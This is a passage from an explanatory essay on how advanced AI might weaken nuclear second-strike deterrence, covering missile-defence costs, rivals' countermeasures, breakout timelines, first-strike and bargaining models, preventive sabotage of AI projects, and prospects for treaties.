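A cost-exchange ratio based on the price of one interceptor also understates the defender's costs, because most of the constellation is over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile in a salvo, and CBO's figures imply 780. To counter one more missile launched from the same place at the same time, the leader would have to spend another $2 billion at Pimpale's prices or $17 billion at CBO's. Scattered launches are easier to handle, because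 different parts of the constellation can respond to each. The system is therefore better suited to stopping a few mobile launchers, which carry one missile each, than to stopping a submarine that can fire about one missile a minute.

Ground-based interceptors may be more affordable. They now cost about $70 million each, but Pimpale thinks AI and better management could reduce that to $3 million. Each could carry many small kill vehicles, which destroy warheads by colliding with them. With 20 on each, 100 interceptors could take ten shots at each of 200 warheads. They would cost $300 million at his price or $7 billion at today's, plus about $2 billion for silos. If the kill vehicles worked, the main obstacle would be telling warheads from decoys rather than cost.

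### How a rival could restore its ability to retaliate

Decoys are a rival's cheapest countermeasure. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning might help distinguish them from warheads, but it needs reliable data on what the decoys look like. Rivals can keep that data secret or alter their missile tests to mislead observers. Pimpale suggests using lasers instead. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the recoil would push a light decoy off course while hardly moving a heavy warhead. A rival could respond with heavier decoys, but its missiles could then carry fewer warheads.

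Rivals can also change how the warheads travel. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, and orbital bombardment systems put a warhead briefly into orbit so it can arrive from an unexpected direction. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that large numbers of such weapons, mixed with decoys, would soon overwhelm any defence. Pimpale is more sceptical, because glide vehicles ride on ordinary rockets, which interceptors in orbit could hit during the boost phase. The vehicles are also heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 normal warheads but only three glide vehicles. Orbital weapons need rockets too big for submarines or mobile launchers, so a rival would have to keep them in silos, where a first strike could reach them.

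Some weapons avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which it could launch from a submarine or perhaps hide on the seabed. Pimpale notes that outsiders have not confirmed that it works. He adds that it could attack only coastal targets, which the leader could protect with sonar and torpedoes. A rival could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities in advance. Fearon asks why this should be impossible when traffickers smuggle in huge volumes of drugs and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A superintelligence might find many of these devices, but the leader would struggle to know whether it had found them all.

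A rival could build more missiles, submarines and launchers. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the forces they already have, and Lamb and Grego see no prospect of stopping a major attack by either. Pimpale agrees about a full attack, but his plan depends on how many of the extra weapons would survive a first strike. He thinks expansion would work for a while, because states know how to mass-produce nuclear weapons, but would fail as AI kept making the leader's weapons cheaper.

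Several other countermeasures would restore deterrence but make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a state afraid of losing its leaders might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps sending it a coded signal. Either would make it harder to prevent retaliation by killing a president, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Launch on warning carries a similar risk. In 1980, an official woke the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning President Carter when a second call told him it was a false alarm. An automatic system might have launched before that call came. Winter-Levy notes that even driving mobile launchers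 faster to avoid detection makes crashes more likely.

Automatic launch and devolved authority also do nothing to get a missile past an interceptor. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme threat that would avoid interceptors altogether. A weaker state could hide a large stockpile of weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate them all there, in the hope of causing a nuclear winter. Pimpale considers a version that uses bombs designed to spread long-lasting fallout. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state making the threat would suffer far more than its distant enemy. Other measures are much safer. Decoys and additional submarines cost money but do not change who decides whether to launch. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, states could station them with their missiles in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior,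 where enemy vessels could not hunt them.

### Could the leader move faster than its rivals adapt?

Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, their arsenals are vulnerable for a time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post, argues that this did not happen in the past partly because new weapons arrived slowly. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. An intelligence explosion could produce a leap of that size or larger.

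The physical parts of a weapons programme limit how fast the leader can go. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that if only part of a process gets faster, the rest sets a minimum for the total time. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly. Two years of experiments and construction remain, so the programme is only five times as fast. Aschenbrenner predicts a century of military progress in less than a decade, which would require the steps that AI cannot speed up to take less than a tenth of the original time. He expects robot factories to speed up many of the physical steps, but the leader would first have to build the factories.

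Armed forces also take time to adopt new weapons. Fearon observes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before a military can use it. Pimpale estimates a breakout time of two to five years from a sufficient lead in AI to the ability to disarm a rival, with missile defence alone taking three to five. His biggest technical doubt is about production, because much of what factory workers know about making things reliably is not written down for an AI to learn.

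Rivals would notice only some of this work. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States used better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, other states might not know that anything had changed. The leading state might therefore secretly learn to find a rival's submarines. But it could not hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and the rival would have several years to respond while they were being launched.

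How much a rival could do in those years depends partly on its own AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as the leader's original system for most of the breakout, even if the breakout took only two years. China also has less computing capacity, partly because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, so it could probably run fewer AI researchers at once, even with equally good models. The American lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Pimpale nevertheless thinks slower AI progress would favour China, because of its greater industrial capacity.

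Pimpale's expectation that AI will become capable enough by the mid-2030s already looks late, at least for software. Writing in 2026, he said AI could complete one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, and he expected systems that could handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Designing and mass-producing interceptors is different work, so progress in software does not show that it will become ten times cheaper. But if the necessary AI arrived in 2028, Pimpale's breakout time would put the danger between 2030 and 2033.

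*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is useful only if it can develop or obtain advanced AI. China could probably use that time to protect its arsenal, and each improvement would give it more time. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its defences would gradually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with models and computing power. The smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable, because they have fewer warheads for a rival to intercept and fewer ways to deliver them.

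## Would the leader dominate, or would threats and bargaining continue?

A leader whose weapons had advanced beyond its rivals' countermeasures would still have to coerce those rivals. Its success would depend on how many nuclear weapons they had left, how much they cared about the dispute, and what they had done when they could see the advantage coming.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. He thinks nuclear weapons turned such conflicts into auctions. Each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war or, in the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to bid higher gets its way. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as the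 strength of its army.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make Kim Jong Un stop developing his own. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over the North but little ability to coerce it.

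The North Korean example makes it hard to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to devastate it, and nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Russia is a better case in one respect, because its arsenal is so large. Winter-Levy says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough to risk escalation.

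A simple model shows what a leader might gain from a partial advantage. Suppose a state gains V if it stands firm and the other side backs down, but loses D if war follows. It should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below V/(V + D). In a dispute worth 5 to the leader and 20 to its rival, where either would lose 100 in a war, the leader will accept a risk of up to 4.8 per cent and the rival up to 16.7 per cent, so the rival has the advantage in bargaining. If better weapons cut the leader's loss in a war to 20, the leader's limit rises to 20 per cent, above the rival's. But if the dispute is over the rival's survival, which it values at 100, the rival will accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. With these numbers, the leader could win many smaller concessions but could not demand surrender.

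### Would a leader use an imperfect strike?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that anything short of a near-perfect first strike would bring dominance. According to a summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal would leave the stakes unchanged, because the surviving 5 per cent could still do vast damage. Five per cent would be about 130 of Russia's 2,606 strategic warheads, or 31 of China's 620.

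An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would still run a one-in-twenty risk of disaster. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She asks whether he would believe it, and whether he would be sure enough to act.

Winter-Levy acknowledges an opposing view, damage limitation, which has long been American policy. Its supporters think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can threaten escalation more credibly. Both views may be partly right. A leader that expected to lose two cities would have little reason to start a war for world domination, but it might take more risks in a crisis than one that expected to lose twenty.

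The summary's other argument is that the United States did not use its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to conquer the world. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. They also did not want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. The Soviet Union still defied the United States during the monopoly, blockading West Berlin in 1948.

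The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence that a leading state might hold back, because American leaders expected the monopoly to end and still did not attack the Soviet Union. But they had few bombs for most of the period, their bombers would have had to get past Soviet defences, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. A state that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself would be much more tempted to strike. The precedent also covers only one government over four years. The Soviet Union did not rely on American restraint, and built its own bomb as quickly as it could.

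Winter-Levy adds that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars. Those defeats show how hard it is to control a hostile country, but a state with the only usable nuclear weapons might not need to occupy anyone. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could demand tribute by threatening to annihilate countries that refused.

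### When would a first strike be worthwhile?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the decision to strike first. V is the value of a successful strike to the attacker, I is the cost of carrying it out, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and π is the probability that it succeeds. On average, striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan assumes that a state that waits will survive, so waiting is worth zero. Striking is then worthwhile only if V exceeds a threshold:

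V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the threshold is 102 when the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success and 6.3 when it has a 95 per cent chance. More destructive retaliation raises the threshold, so if D were 1,000, even an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of success would need a prize worth about 54.

The formula treats success as all or nothing, so it does not cover a strike that leaves a few dozen warheads. It also assumes the attacker knows π, which would be hard to estimate. The most serious omission is the fear that the other side will strike first. Suppose a state that waits has a probability q of being attacked and suffering the same loss D. Waiting is then worth −qD, and the threshold falls to [I + (1 − π − q)D] / π.

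| Chance that the strike succeeds | Threshold with no fear of attack | With a 5% chance of attack | With a 10% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 92 | 82 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 1.1 | −4.2 |

A negative threshold means the state would strike even if victory brought nothing except safety from the other side's attack. Fear can be decisive when a strike would probably work, but makes little difference when it would probably fail. Fearon likewise thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike in cold blood. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

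Tan argues that the race to build AGI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. In his model, π is the probability that AGI does what its makers intend, and D is the loss from a global catastrophe if it does not. The catastrophe would ruin both states, whichever of them deployed the system. Each state therefore faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, whether it or its rival goes first, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two options. If the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying AGI is I/π, which is only 2 when I is 1 and π is 50 per cent, however large D is. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

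He also claims that the losing state would have no credible second strike, because the winner's AGI would give it absolute domination in every field. Fearon disagrees because he expects a state without AGI to keep some way of destroying the winner's cities, which it could threaten to use if the winner tried to take it over. Such a threat might not stop anyone from building AGI, but it would make conquest with AGI much more dangerous for the winner. Tan assumes in the model that the loser is helpless, so the model can't be used to show that Fearon is wrong.

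The cancellation also depends on the rival going ahead whatever the first state does. If the first state's restraint made the rival more likely to hold back, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan notes that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

### Dominance below the nuclear threshold

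In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe two advantages that AI could give a state over its rivals. Subnuclear dominance would let it win conflicts that stay below the nuclear level, though its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would leave rivals unable to resist effectively, even with nuclear weapons.

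Goldstein and Salib describe what the lesser advantage might mean. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States and an American threat of nuclear war over it would not have been believable. Nuclear powers generally keep such proxy wars conventional, and the side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state with a large lead in AI might therefore start many more such wars. If it avoided invading nuclear powers, the risk of all-out nuclear war might not rise much. Similarly, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

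Fearon is less sure that AI would help the attacker even in conventional war. Armies have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to hit there. He expects AI to favour defence once more than one state has it, although the first state to get it might seize some territory before then.

The leader would also struggle to tell where one kind of dominance ends and the other begins. It would have to guess which interests its rivals would run nuclear risks to protect, and it might guess wrong if it were used to winning proxy wars. Fearon lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan among the places where such risks have arisen or could arise.

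### Why rivals might attack before the lead is complete

A leader could promise never to exploit its advantage, but once it was strong enough to break the promise safely, its rivals would have no way to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a rival expects that a war today would leave it with 30 per cent of what the two states are contesting, after subtracting its losses, but that the leader could later force it down to 10 per cent. Both would prefer a lasting agreement that gave the rival 40 per cent to war. But if the rival does not believe that the agreement will last, war today looks better than waiting.

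This is a motive for preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers among the possible targets. The means range from missiles to cyberattack, sabotage and assassination. All-out war against a nuclear power would be suicidal. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that a state might gamble on a limited attack that removed its rival's lead without provoking nuclear retaliation.

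Their paper's title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that other states will keep pace if they can steal the programme's research, leaving the United States without a decisive lead, and may attack if they cannot. Tighter security could also make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the work in fewer places.

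Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, did not know how close the programme was to achieving it, or thought they could win. They consider secrecy unlikely, since a programme of this size would need a lot of electricity, equipment and staff. A rival that thought it could win would have less reason to attack, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking falling behind.

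A middle outcome is possible, in which spies steal enough to keep a rival only a few months behind. That could leave the leader with a useful advantage and the rival with enough hope not to start a war. Mueller says that China might even be content for the Americans to reach AGI first, expecting that it could copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would be counterproductive, because China would want to spy on them.

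### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to create stability, a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would make clear that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage would start with covert measures and cyberattacks and move on to bombing data centres if those failed. If every state expected this response, none would make the attempt. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the strategy as a way for great powers to avoid dangerous instability and escalation.

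The main objection is that sabotage is much less dependable than nuclear retaliation. A state can recognise a nuclear attack on its cities, and a few surviving warheads are enough to punish the attacker. Recognising when an AI project had become intolerable would be far harder, and an attack at that point might only delay the project. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to track a rival's progress towards AGI precisely. He adds that the American AI industry is too large and diverse for a few small attacks to cripple it.

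A threat to answer sabotage with sabotage might not deter much either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. Leaders could make MAIM more reliable by leaving their data centres exposed, but this would also invite attacks from anyone else who wanted to harm them. Mueller observes that a state must trade off protecting itself to deter attack against staying vulnerable to reassure its rivals.

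Mueller also argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the technology itself. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government could still attack because it thought its rival was about to become capable of one. He therefore advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI. That will be difficult for the United States, because AI companies are heard more on the subject than the government is, and exciting predictions help them attract investment.

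Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues also see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

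They do not rule out war, however. The United States risked war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn violent. Their doubts are most persuasive now, while few governments act as though a decisive advantage is close. They would be less persuasive if American talk of winning the race convinced China that such an advantage was close.

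### Could a treaty hold?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that an agreement to limit superintelligence would collapse, at least while the race is close. He argues that breaking the agreement would be too easy and too rewarding, because a state that secretly resumed work could begin an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive lead within months. Each side would also fear that the other was about to cheat. He prefers that the United States build a healthy lead before offering China an agreement. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China will not start a preventive war before the lead is complete, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without suffering unacceptable harm.

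Katzke and Futerman think the incentives favour restraint more than Aschenbrenner allows. In their model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

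The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at only 2 because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy at home. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and an agreement would need penalties to survive. Aschenbrenner's pessimism makes much more sense if winning alone is a great prize than if the winner would probably suffer too.

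To be confident, each side also needs a way to check that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, say that military and civilian AI are virtually indistinguishable and that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. Companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, suggests that governments could account for the use of large stocks of advanced chips, since a chip can do only so many calculations per second and few companies make the best ones. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so such controls might work only for a time.

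States could also limit the systems that threaten their ability to launch a second strike, instead of limiting AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Fearon says the withdrawal appears to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. A similar limit on interceptors in orbit would be fairly easy to check, but inspectors would have little chance of detecting a secret improvement in submarine tracking.
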